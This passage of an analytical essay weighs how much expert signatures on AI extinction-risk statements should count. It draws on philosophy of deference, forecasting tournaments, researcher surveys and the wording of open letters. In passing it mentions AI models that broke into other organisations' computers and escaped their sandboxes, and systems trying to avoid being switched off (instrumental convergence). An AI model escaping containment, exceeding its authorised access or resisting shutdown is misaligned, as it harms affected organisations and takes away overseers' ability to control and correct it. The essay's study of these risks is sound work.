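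Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". By his account, she complains that journalists treat people in the industry as authorities whether they are enthusiastic or terrified, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Bender wants "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the power of technology companies.

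Ball and Bender still want readers to defer to authorities, but to different ones. Ball relies on the neuroscientist Anil Seth for the view that fluent language tempts people to see consciousness where there is none, and he notes that very few cognitive scientists share Hinton's suspicion that today's AI has some awareness. Deferring to these experts on consciousness is reasonable, because building a neural network doesn't make someone an authority on minds. It gives readers a reason to discount Hinton's view on consciousness, but they still have to judge the risk of extinction, since AI models can do harm whether or not they are conscious, as some did when they broke into other organisations' computers.

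Ball recognises that the source of the warnings can't settle the matter, and says the real counter-argument concerns how the industry frames the debate. One of his examples is artificial general intelligence, often defined as AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as an average human. He argues that in practice the term means whichever abilities are measurable and commercially useful, and that it is meaningless as a description of human intelligence. He may be right, but a machine could be dangerous without matching any good description of human intelligence. He also quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, as warning that rules built around "a future fantasy" would neglect existing technology. This objection depends on the danger being a fantasy. If the danger is real, attending to it might still take time away from addressing other harms, but it would not be a mere distraction.

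Ball's most useful observation for a reader of signatory lists is that the warnings are not new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. If Coxon and Hubinger are mainly repeating arguments that have been in print for over a decade, a reader can assess those arguments directly, and the two names then add little. Their names add more if they are reacting to something they have seen inside a laboratory. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, seems closer to the second case. Semafor reports that he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe, but now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of it very soon. A reader who knows only the older arguments has not assessed whatever changed Christiano's mind.

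### A reader who can follow 60% of the argument

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his equation assumes a reader who can assess the whole argument, and that nobody can do without authority completely. An expert with thirty years' experience may judge a step in an argument by an intuition that a newcomer can't reproduce. Some evidence is also unpublished. Alexander credits an unreleased OpenAI model with solving the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI's staff could study that model before outsiders could.

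A reader can also follow every step of an argument and still not know what is missing from it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that the case for a "fast take-off", in which AI goes very quickly from modest abilities to overwhelming ones, had significant gaps in the early and mid-2000s. Its proponents had not dealt with many of the possible arguments for a slower take-off. Those arguments later appeared in print and changed a number of people's minds. A reader in 2005 who found no mistake in the published case might have become much too confident in a fast take-off. Yudkowsky acknowledges the general problem, noting that good authorities are more likely to know of any counter-evidence.

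Even well-informed people can disagree about the same evidence. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* describes a 2022 email exchange about GPT-3. Pinker and several others were more impressed by the model's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. At least one group was weighing the evidence wrongly. Neither could be sure that it had "fully assessed" the evidence, so each had some reason to care what the other thought.

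An invented example shows how much a specialist can add. Suppose an argument for some claim about AI has ten steps. A reader finds six of them sound but lacks the training to check the other four, and thinks there is an even chance that all four are sound. If they are, the reader would give the claim an 80% probability. If any of them fails, the reader would give it 20%, since a claim can be true even when an argument for it is bad. Averaging the two gives the reader a probability of 50%.

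A specialist then checks the four remaining steps. Suppose specialists endorse sound steps 90% of the time and faulty ones 30% of the time, because they sometimes miss mistakes. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability that the steps are sound from 50% to 75%. The probability of the claim itself rises to 65%.

| What the reader knows | Probability of the claim |
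|---|---|
| Six steps are sound | 50% |
| Six are sound, and a specialist endorses the other four | 65% |
| Six are sound, and a specialist rejects the other four | about 28% |
| All ten are sound | 80% |
| All ten are sound, and a specialist endorses them | 80% |

The last two rows show screening off, where the specialist's opinion adds nothing once the reader knows whether the argument is sound. Hardly any reader of an AI-risk statement knows that, so for nearly all of them the opinion still counts. It counts for less than the ratio of 3 suggests, because that ratio applies to the argument and the reader also cares about the claim. For the claim, the endorsement has a ratio of about 1.9. The rejection moves the reader further than the endorsement does, because these specialists rarely reject sound steps. A name missing from a signatory list is much weaker evidence than a rejection, as LeCun's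 absence showed.

This specialist is also more helpful than most signatories, because the reader knows which four steps the specialist checked, whereas a signature on the CAIS statement doesn't show what the signatory has examined. A reader unsure about the claims on biological weapons would learn little from a neural-network researcher's signature and more from a virologist's.

### Huemer's case against thinking it through

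The example assumes that the reader's own checks are reliable. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2005) doubts that they usually are. In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* he compares three ways for an ordinary person to approach a public controversy: adopting the view most experts hold, suspending judgement, or assessing the evidence personally. Teachers tend to recommend the third, which Huemer thinks is usually the worst. Nobody would tell a friend with chronic abdominal pain to ignore the doctors and work out a diagnosis alone. Similarly, someone choosing between an instrument that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time would choose the first, even if the second were their own eyes.

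Huemer argues that the gain from combining a layperson's impression with the experts' views would be insignificant, because the layperson's impression deserves so little weight in comparison, and that people tend to trust their own impressions too much. Suppose, using his percentages, that an expert is right 80% of the time and a reader 60%, that the two possible answers are equally likely at the outset, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the expert is right about 73% of the time. A sensible reader therefore always sides with the expert and is right 80% of the time, the same as if they hadn't thought about the question. Readers who always follow their own impression are right only 60% of the time.

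But this holds only for a reader who wants a yes-or-no answer. The expert's opinion alone justifies 80% confidence. If the reader's own assessment agrees, the figure rises to 86%, and if it disagrees, it falls to 73%. Those differences matter to a reader who wants to know how probable a danger is, provided they don't give their own view too much weight.

Huemer's advice gives little support to signatory lists either. He recommends following experts where they have a consensus, and says the best way to find one is a poll. A signatory list isn't a poll, because it includes only people who agreed to the text. Where experts disagree, he recommends suspending judgement, because a layperson is unlikely to succeed where they have failed. Singal notes that some smart people take the threat of extinction seriously and others call it hysterical nonsense. A reader who followed Huemer would then believe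 neither Hinton nor Pinker on the subject, and would neither try to settle it alone nor conclude that the danger is negligible.

Huemer allows an exception when bias has kept many experts from seriously trying to assess the question and the question is not hard to settle. Ball's account of the industry suggests such bias, but Huemer says that possible bias isn't enough without evidence that ordinary people are less biased. Ball's own history makes that doubtful. He traces public fear of intelligent machines through *Frankenstein*, *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*, and people who grew up with those stories are not obviously neutral judges of whether AI will turn on its makers.

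Somebody still has to assess the arguments. Huemer considers the objection that most philosophers recommend critical thinking, so a layperson who deferred to them would have to reject his paper. He replies that he is writing for philosophers, who must judge his case on its merits before anyone can sensibly defer to them about it. Likewise, signatures on AI-risk statements are evidence for laypeople only if enough of the signatories worked through the arguments. If most of them signed because Hinton had, a layperson who defers to them is in effect deferring to Hinton.

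Huemer's critics defend critical thinking on different grounds. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, ties its value to forming a "critical identity" as well as to reliability. That may be a good reason to study the arguments about AI, but it doesn't make a layperson's conclusion about extinction more likely to be correct. Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, argues that reasonable trust in authorities already involves critical thinking. This seems right, because a person who defers still has to decide whom to trust and about what. A reader who can't judge an argument about neural networks may still be able to find out how well the people who build them have predicted their effects.

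## Whether expertise in AI extends to forecasts of its risks

Predicting what AI systems will do to the world takes forecasting expertise, meaning proven accuracy in predicting a given kind of outcome. This differs from the field expertise, or proven competence in a discipline, needed to build the systems. Researchers such as Hinton and Bengio plainly have field expertise, but much of the weight given to their signatures on a warning about extinction comes from the assumption that people with field expertise also have some forecasting expertise.

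### Four parts of an extinction forecast

For AI to cause human extinction in the way most of the warnings have in mind, four things have to happen. AI systems become capable enough to threaten humanity as a whole. Some of those systems act harmfully, because of goals of their own or because someone directs them to. Governments, companies and armed forces fail to stop them. And the harm reaches practically everybody, including people in places with no internet connection. Different disciplines bear on each part, and forecasters find out whether they were right at very different speeds:

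| Part of the forecast | Disciplines that bear on it | When forecasters learn the result |
|---|---|---|
| Future capabilities | Machine learning, chip engineering, economics | Within months or a few years |
| Behaviour of capable systems | Machine learning, AI safety research, computer security | Quickly for existing systems, not yet for far more capable ones |
| Human response | Political science, law, economics, military strategy | After years, with many causes mixed together |
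| Total harm | Epidemiology, biology, logistics, demography | From smaller disasters only |

An AI researcher usually knows a lot about AI systems' capabilities and something about their behaviour. But they may know no more than any other well-read person about whether governments would cooperate in an emergency, or whether an engineered disease could reach every inhabited island.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives the four parts probabilities of 60%, 30%, 30% and 20%, each assuming that the earlier parts have happened. The chance of extinction by this route is their product, about 1.1%. An AI expert then signs a warning, and the reader treats the signature as evidence about capabilities alone, with a likelihood ratio of 3. The probability for capabilities rises from 60% to 82%, but the chance of extinction rises only from 1.1% to 1.5%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio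 of about 1.4.

The other three parts make a much larger difference. Doubling all three takes the total from 1.1% to 8.6%, and halving them takes it to 0.14%. An expert on capabilities can do little to narrow that range.

### Trespassing on other people's fields

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for experts who pass judgement on matters outside their competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against atomic weapons. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

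On Ballantyne's definition, an expert has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. A trespasser lacks the evidence, the skill or both. Pauling's trespassing is easy to spot, but Ballantyne thinks more common cases involve what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. For example, working out what killed the dinosaurs takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. The question of whether AI will kill humanity is at least as mixed, and there is no past event to study.

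Ballantyne's rule is that experts have a reason to lower their confidence when they recognise that another field has relevant evidence or skills they lack, unless they have a good defence. One of the three defences he considers is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as most people would say of astrology. An AI researcher could hardly say that of political science or epidemiology. Another is that the expert's own evidence already settles the question. Ballantyne replies that if anyone had such evidence, it would be odd for the debate to continue.

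The most promising defence for an AI researcher who forecasts AI's risks is that their skills transfer. In a 1941 replication of a 1908 experiment, which Ballantyne describes, boys at a school in Cincinnati fired BB guns at an underwater target. The experimenters explained to one group how water bends light. When they moved the target to a different depth, that group needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had only practised. The knowledge transferred because the same law of refraction applies at both depths. Similarly, a researcher who understands why larger models have improved may be able to forecast the next model's test scores. But that understanding seems unlikely to help predict whether a government will shut down a data centre. Ballantyne also points out that even when skills transfer, someone judging questions outside their field still lacks the other field's evidence.

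Experts can also avoid trespassing by making conditional claims. A researcher who says that capable systems will do a certain thing *if* nobody restrains them leaves others to judge whether anyone will, and Ballantyne counts such claims as part of the expert's own field. The prediction in the October 2026 letter on cyberattacks, that break-ins will become more frequent and worse unless developers change their practices, is fairly close to this. The CAIS sentence has no such condition, so its signatories are vouching for a judgement that depends on all four parts.

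Noah Smith objects in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* that Ballantyne never properly explains who decides which group owns which territory, or whether trespassing might do some good. This objection is strong for AI risk because no discipline owns the question of extinction. If only people with expertise in all four parts could discuss it, nobody could. Ballantyne would answer that outsiders are welcome to investigate, but that he objects to confident answers. Levy and Varley are more permissive in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassers can justify themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they have a good sense of how and to whom they should defer. On that view, an AI researcher who is worried about engineered pandemics may say so, but should take it very seriously if virologists think the scenario wouldn't work.

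The rule applies equally to people who play down the danger. Steven Pinker is outside his expertise when he judges what future AI systems will be able to do, as is Yann LeCun when he judges how institutions will respond. Both have a reason to be less confident, but this doesn't give them or the signatories a reason to switch sides.

### Regularity and feedback

Ballantyne explains why experts should doubt themselves outside their field. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when anyone's judgement about a subject is reliable. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement is often flawed, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who make good decisions under pressure without comparing options. They had expected to disagree about when to trust judgement, but found that they mostly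 agreed.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that people develop skilled intuition only when their environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and they learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, because infections produce early signs and the nurses had seen many sick infants. Stock pickers also get plenty of practice, but public information doesn't reliably predict a share's future price, because if it did, the price would already reflect it. People can't reliably tell from their own feeling of confidence whether an intuition is skilled or faulty.

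Kahneman and Klein also think that most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning real skill at some of their tasks and little at others. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Both professionals and the people watching them find it difficult to see where the professionals' skill ends.

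AI research seems likely to produce this pattern. An engineer who changes how a model trains can often find out within days or weeks whether the change helped. Researchers also get some feedback on how systems behave, including from recent cases in which models escaped their sandboxes. But nobody has had repeated practice at predicting how societies respond to machines more capable than people.

The limited feedback available on the larger question could be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. A warning about AI can instead prevent the disaster it predicts, by leading to precautions that work, and the forecaster then looks foolish. A reassuring forecast can also seem right for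 years if the danger begins only with systems that don't exist yet.

But Kahneman and Klein are writing about intuition, and a good theory can sometimes replace feedback. Astronomers can predict whether the eclipse in Goldman's example will happen in 2130 because their theory of orbits has passed many tests. An AI researcher with a comparable theory of how very capable systems behave wouldn't need to have observed earlier extinctions to forecast one. No such theory exists yet, so a forecast of extinction depends a good deal on judgement.

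The political scientist Philip Tetlock tested how well that kind of judgement works in politics. He collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or gave advice on political and economic trends for a living, and published the results in 2005. The questions typically asked whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts, though highly educated, were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. This bears most directly on the part of an extinction forecast that concerns how people would respond, because even specialists in politics have a poor record there.

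Kahneman and Klein go further and say the task "is simply impossible", because history is too complex. Tetlock's result doesn't quite prove that, since his experts might have been using poor methods. In later tournaments he found people who consistently made accurate predictions about geopolitics and economics, mostly over periods of up to two years. He called them superforecasters, and in 2022 they compared their views on AI with those of specialists.

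### Specialists and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other risks. The participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. FRI offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive written explanations. Scott Alexander explained in *The Extinction Tournament* that the idea was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction to produce good estimates on which everyone could converge.

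The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters didn't converge. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as reducing the population below 5,000) by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that for extinction from all causes, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', at 6% and 1%, with the largest disagreement in percentage points over AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the difference may reflect how dangerous they think the world is in general.

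A survey after the tournament helps to show where the two groups parted. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The table compares the answers with the respondents' forecasts from the tournament itself:

| Median probability | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' answer divided by superforecasters' |
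|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | about 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | about 2.3 |

Only 21 to 23 AI experts answered these questions, and the survey defined extinction less carefully than the tournament had, so the exact ratios mean little, but the pattern makes sense. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed AGI, which suggests that their original estimate was low largely because they doubted AGI would arrive in time. AI experts should know more than superforecasters about when AGI will arrive. The gap that remains after assuming AGI is about what would happen next, and the experts have a much weaker claim to know better about that.

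The teams' written explanations support this reading. Doubters often argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and others mentioned uncontacted tribes. An AI system trying to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt them down. These arguments concern biology, geography and logistics as well as an AI's goals. A researcher who trains neural networks can assess claims about an AI's goals better than most people, but has no special authority on the rest.

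Knowledge of AI may not be what caused the experts' higher estimates of the risk. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that treats extinction risks as one of the world's most important problems. Experts were also much more likely to drop out (51% against 19%), so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. But many superforecasters leaned the other way, suspecting that recent progress in AI was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before. The superforecasters also finished their forecasts a month before ChatGPT appeared.

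Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed version of the study, that neither side materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers think this would be puzzling if everyone were carefully weighing clues about the future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when any embarrassment from a wrong forecast is far off. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, which fits that explanation. It also fits a simpler one, that they expected much the same as everyone else for the next few years and disagreed about what would follow.

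The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a smaller project to find the source of the disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes this work with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Because the organisers picked people with opposing views, we can't infer much about experts in general from the size of the gap. But the project shows that people can discuss the same evidence at length and still differ by a factor of more than 100.

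Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 now, so the tournament also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. People who did this well tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Their accuracy might reflect good judgement, but it is poor evidence about how likely extinction is. Superforecasters did better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who had often discussed forecasts with one another and so had a better idea of what the others thought.

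### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the first 38 of its 172 questions. Four concerned tests of AI: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts) and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Later models have left all four results far behind, but they are still a fair test of what people expected in 2022. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened:

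| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated the progress, but the superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of only 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. The ratios in the last column are likelihood ratios for the hypothesis that the experts had the better picture of AI progress. If the four results were independent, the product of their ratios would be about 65, which would be very strong evidence. They aren't independent, because faster progress in general would raise all four scores. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3, which is still a decent reason to prefer the experts on capabilities.

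The results on climate technology are a reason for caution, because there the domain experts were further from the truth than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. One explanation for why experts did better on AI and worse on climate technology is that people tend to expect fast progress in technologies they work on, and AI happened to progress fast. If so, the AI experts' better forecasts owe less to inside knowledge than the table suggests.

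Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own domains were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

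For readers of signatory lists, the most important result is that forecasters' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their beliefs about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. If the accurate forecasters had been much more worried than the inaccurate ones, or calmer, readers would have had a reason to shift their own views in the same direction. Without such a difference, readers can't decide between 3% and 0.38% by asking who was better at predicting the next two or three years.

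The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and others, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. So the underestimation of 2022 persisted, even among people who had by then seen several years of rapid improvement.

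Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than experts do. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while experts gave 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) puts the median date for AGI at 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definitions and participants differ, so the two sets of forecasts aren't directly comparable, but the change is what one would expect if years of visible results had brought the groups together on capabilities. Nothing comparable has happened to settle their disagreement about extinction.

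Readers can misunderstand what even a careful panel measures. An early question in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that even the slowest scenario came close to AGI. The question's form also made the answers easy to mistake for probabilities. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, so an answer of 25% is not a 25% probability of rapid progress. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

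### What researchers say when someone asks them

Forecasting tournaments involve dozens of specialists, while surveys can reach thousands. Unlike a signatory list, surveys also include people who aren't worried. The largest are by AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly asked AI researchers about the future of their field. Katja Grace and colleagues ran its latest published survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. Over half of the 1,580 respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and Alexander used this survey to argue against the theory of a corporate plot.

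Their answers don't show that 10% is accurate. Respondents are also self-selected, even though AI Impacts invites people based on their publications at leading AI conferences. About 17% of those invited answered in 2022, and about 15% in 2023. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about its future, although those who think the subject is overblown may also feel strongly enough to respond.

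The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, some researchers were asked for the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. If both groups were reasoning consistently, the second figure would not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome.

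The forecasts of dates were also inconsistent. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they did not give a 50% chance that all human jobs would be fully automatable until 2116. The second question adds little to the first apart from cost and a list of occupations, yet it produced a date almost 70 years later. Researchers with a settled forecast would not have given such different answers.

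Members of the public are even more sensitive to the form of a question. In a survey linked to the 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when the question used percentages, and 1 in 15 million when it used odds alongside examples of rare events. Experts should be harder to sway because they have usually thought about the subject before, as an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute suggested in a comment on its announcement. But the AI Impacts results show that changing a few words can double even the experts' median estimate, which suggests that their underlying judgements are rough.

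Researchers may also know less about the arguments about AI risk than their job titles suggest. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. This idea is one of the main reasons people who study the problem expect capable systems to behave dangerously. The least concerned participants were the least familiar with such concepts.

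Some sceptics might worry if they read more about AI safety. But people who already worry are also more likely to read about it, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations. A researcher can also understand an idea without knowing its name.

A sceptic could reply that knowing the vocabulary of AI safety is like knowing the vocabulary of astrology. Ballantyne allows this defence in principle, since he dismisses astrologers even though they have evidence and skills he lacks. But he warns that it is easy to declare another field worthless and much harder to tell reliably whether it is. A researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence isn't in a position to make that judgement about AI safety. Field's survey is therefore a reason to give less weight to an AI researcher's opinion about the behaviour of capable systems, whether worried or calm, unless there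 is some sign that they have studied the question.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Critics of Hinton often cite his 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis.

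One miss is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. Suppose a good forecaster is right 80% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time. A prediction picked at random would then be wrong 20% of the time for the good forecaster and 50% for the poor one, so a miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 for the claim that Hinton is good. A reader who thought that claim 50% likely would lower the probability to 29%. But this prediction wasn't picked at random, since people remember it because it was striking and wrong. Suppose Hinton has made 20 public predictions. A critic who searched them all would find at least one miss about 99% of the time if he is a good forecaster, and practically always if he is a poor one. The likelihood ratio is then very close to 1, so the miss is almost no evidence about his skill.

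The same reasoning applies to Hinton's successes. He persisted with neural networks when most of the field had given up on them, and he was right. But people who persisted with ideas that failed don't become famous, so a reader who starts with a famous scientist will nearly always find a risky idea that succeeded. A fair test would compare all of Hinton's checkable predictions, written down before anyone knew the results, with what other people expected at the time.

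The radiology case illustrates how a forecast can go wrong. Researchers can directly test how well a model reads scans, but whether hospitals need fewer radiologists also depends on regulation, liability, demand for scans and radiologists' other work. A leading expert in image recognition could still get the employment forecast badly wrong. One example can't establish that experts are generally better at forecasting capabilities than social outcomes, but it fits the findings of the tournament and Tetlock's study.

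### Certainty in either direction

Nobody can learn to forecast human extinction from past cases, because there are none and never will be. The best evidence of AI researchers' forecasting ability concerns benchmark scores a few years ahead, and even there they have underestimated progress. This evidence gives their signatures real weight on the claim that very capable systems may arrive soon, but much less on whether institutions would cope, or whether a disaster would kill billions of people or everyone.

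These limits also apply to people who say there is nothing to worry about, because being sure that something unprecedented is very unlikely takes forecasting skill too. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can do with rare or unprecedented events. Sceptics do have less to establish, since a forecaster who thinks extinction is likely needs all four parts to be fairly likely, while a sceptic needs only one to be very unlikely. The superforecasters were trying to find such a part when they raised the point about remote populations.

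Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure of an argument that puts the chance of extinction at 0.1%, and would put it at 5% if the argument were wrong. The overall chance is then about 0.6%, six times what the argument alone implies, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If a pessimist is 90% sure of an argument that puts the chance at 99%, and would otherwise say 5%, the overall chance is about 90%, which makes survival ten times as likely as the argument alone implies. Nobody on either side has a record of long-range forecasts about AI that would justify being much more than 90% sure of such an argument, so readers should discount both LeCun's confidence that the danger is small and any signatory's confidence that disaster is coming.

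## How statements are worded and signatories recruited

A signatory's forecasting skill matters only for the claims they endorse, and a statement's organisers have a lot of control over those claims. The organisers write the text, approach the people they want as launch signatories, and decide which later names to publish. These choices affect both probabilities in a signature's likelihood ratio.

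### Short sentences and long lists

CAIS kept its statement to 22 words because the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, told the New York Times that the group hadn't wanted to push for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". A long menu would also have lost him signatories. If 95% of sympathetic experts would accept each proposal, and their objections to different proposals are unrelated, only about 21% would accept all 30.

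The drawback of a short, mild statement is that each signature asserts less. Suppose experts' private estimates of the risk of extinction respond somewhat to the facts, as in this invented example:

| Expert's estimate of the risk | Share of experts if the danger is serious | Share of experts if the danger is slight |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 30% | 50% |
| From 1% up to 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 10% or more | 30% | 10% |

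Suppose everyone at 1% or above would sign a statement that the risk deserves attention. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of 70/50, or 1.4, as evidence that the danger is serious. Only the people in the last row would sign a statement that the risk is 10% or more, and their signatures have a ratio of 3. More than twice as many people would sign the milder statement, whether or not the danger is serious. But for a reader who starts at 20%, one signature on the milder statement raises the probability of serious danger to only 26%, while one on the stronger statement raises it to 43%.

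An expert's signature is weaker evidence when the statement is mild, but a refusal from an expert who has read it is stronger counterevidence. Refusing to sign the milder sentence has a likelihood ratio of 0.6, compared with 0.78 for the stronger one.

The wording also affects who signs. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the CAIS sentence, which did not call for restrictions. The Superintelligence Statement does call for them, and no leader of an AI company had signed it when *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compared the two in October 2025. But the Superintelligence Statement has far more signatures. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter counted over 50,000 soon after the statement's launch, and described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders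 and politicians of the left and right. A strong demand can therefore collect more names than a weak one if its organisers invite the whole public to sign.

### Asking for the option to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* was written for employees of the companies it might one day restrain, who are much harder to recruit. Its organisers hedged nearly every claim. The statement says that the companies believe they "could be close" to automating AI research, and that society "may need the option to buy time". The signatories ask only for the tools to pace AI development, not for an immediate slowdown.

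The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* how the letter's wording attracted signatories. The organisers asked for groundwork rather than immediate intervention. They used "pacing" instead of older terms such as "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown", which already had opponents. They also didn't spell out the full extent of the threat to human survival. An employee could therefore sign without believing that the evidence yet justified a slowdown.

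Zvi places the letter on the "Pareto frontier" of what a letter can say and who will sign it, meaning that the organisers couldn't have said more without losing signatories, or attracted more signatories without saying less. This may be true, but checking it would require showing other drafts to the same employees. Zvi endorsed the text, though he would have been more explicit about the existential risks. Presumably many signatories did the same, while others signed because the text went no further.

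*Pacing the Frontier* asks the government to help create the ability to pace AI. On launch day, 70 of its 1,134 signatories had left a public comment. David Clyde of OpenAI was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but he preferred a researched plan to one improvised in a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Lauren Deason of Meta said people needed much more clarity about what the ability to pace AI meant.

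These signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is and about what to do, but they agree that a way to slow down should exist in case the world needs one. Someone can want that while thinking the world will probably never need it. The signatures are still some evidence of danger, because an employee who was sure that AI progress would stay manageable would have little reason to sign.

News reports didn't always preserve the distinction. Fortune (2026) wrote in its opening sentence that the signatories wanted tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary", but its photo caption described them as calling on the government "to help pace AI development". A reader who saw only the caption would have thought that over a thousand people had signed a stronger request than they actually did.

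### Private invitations and the first signatories

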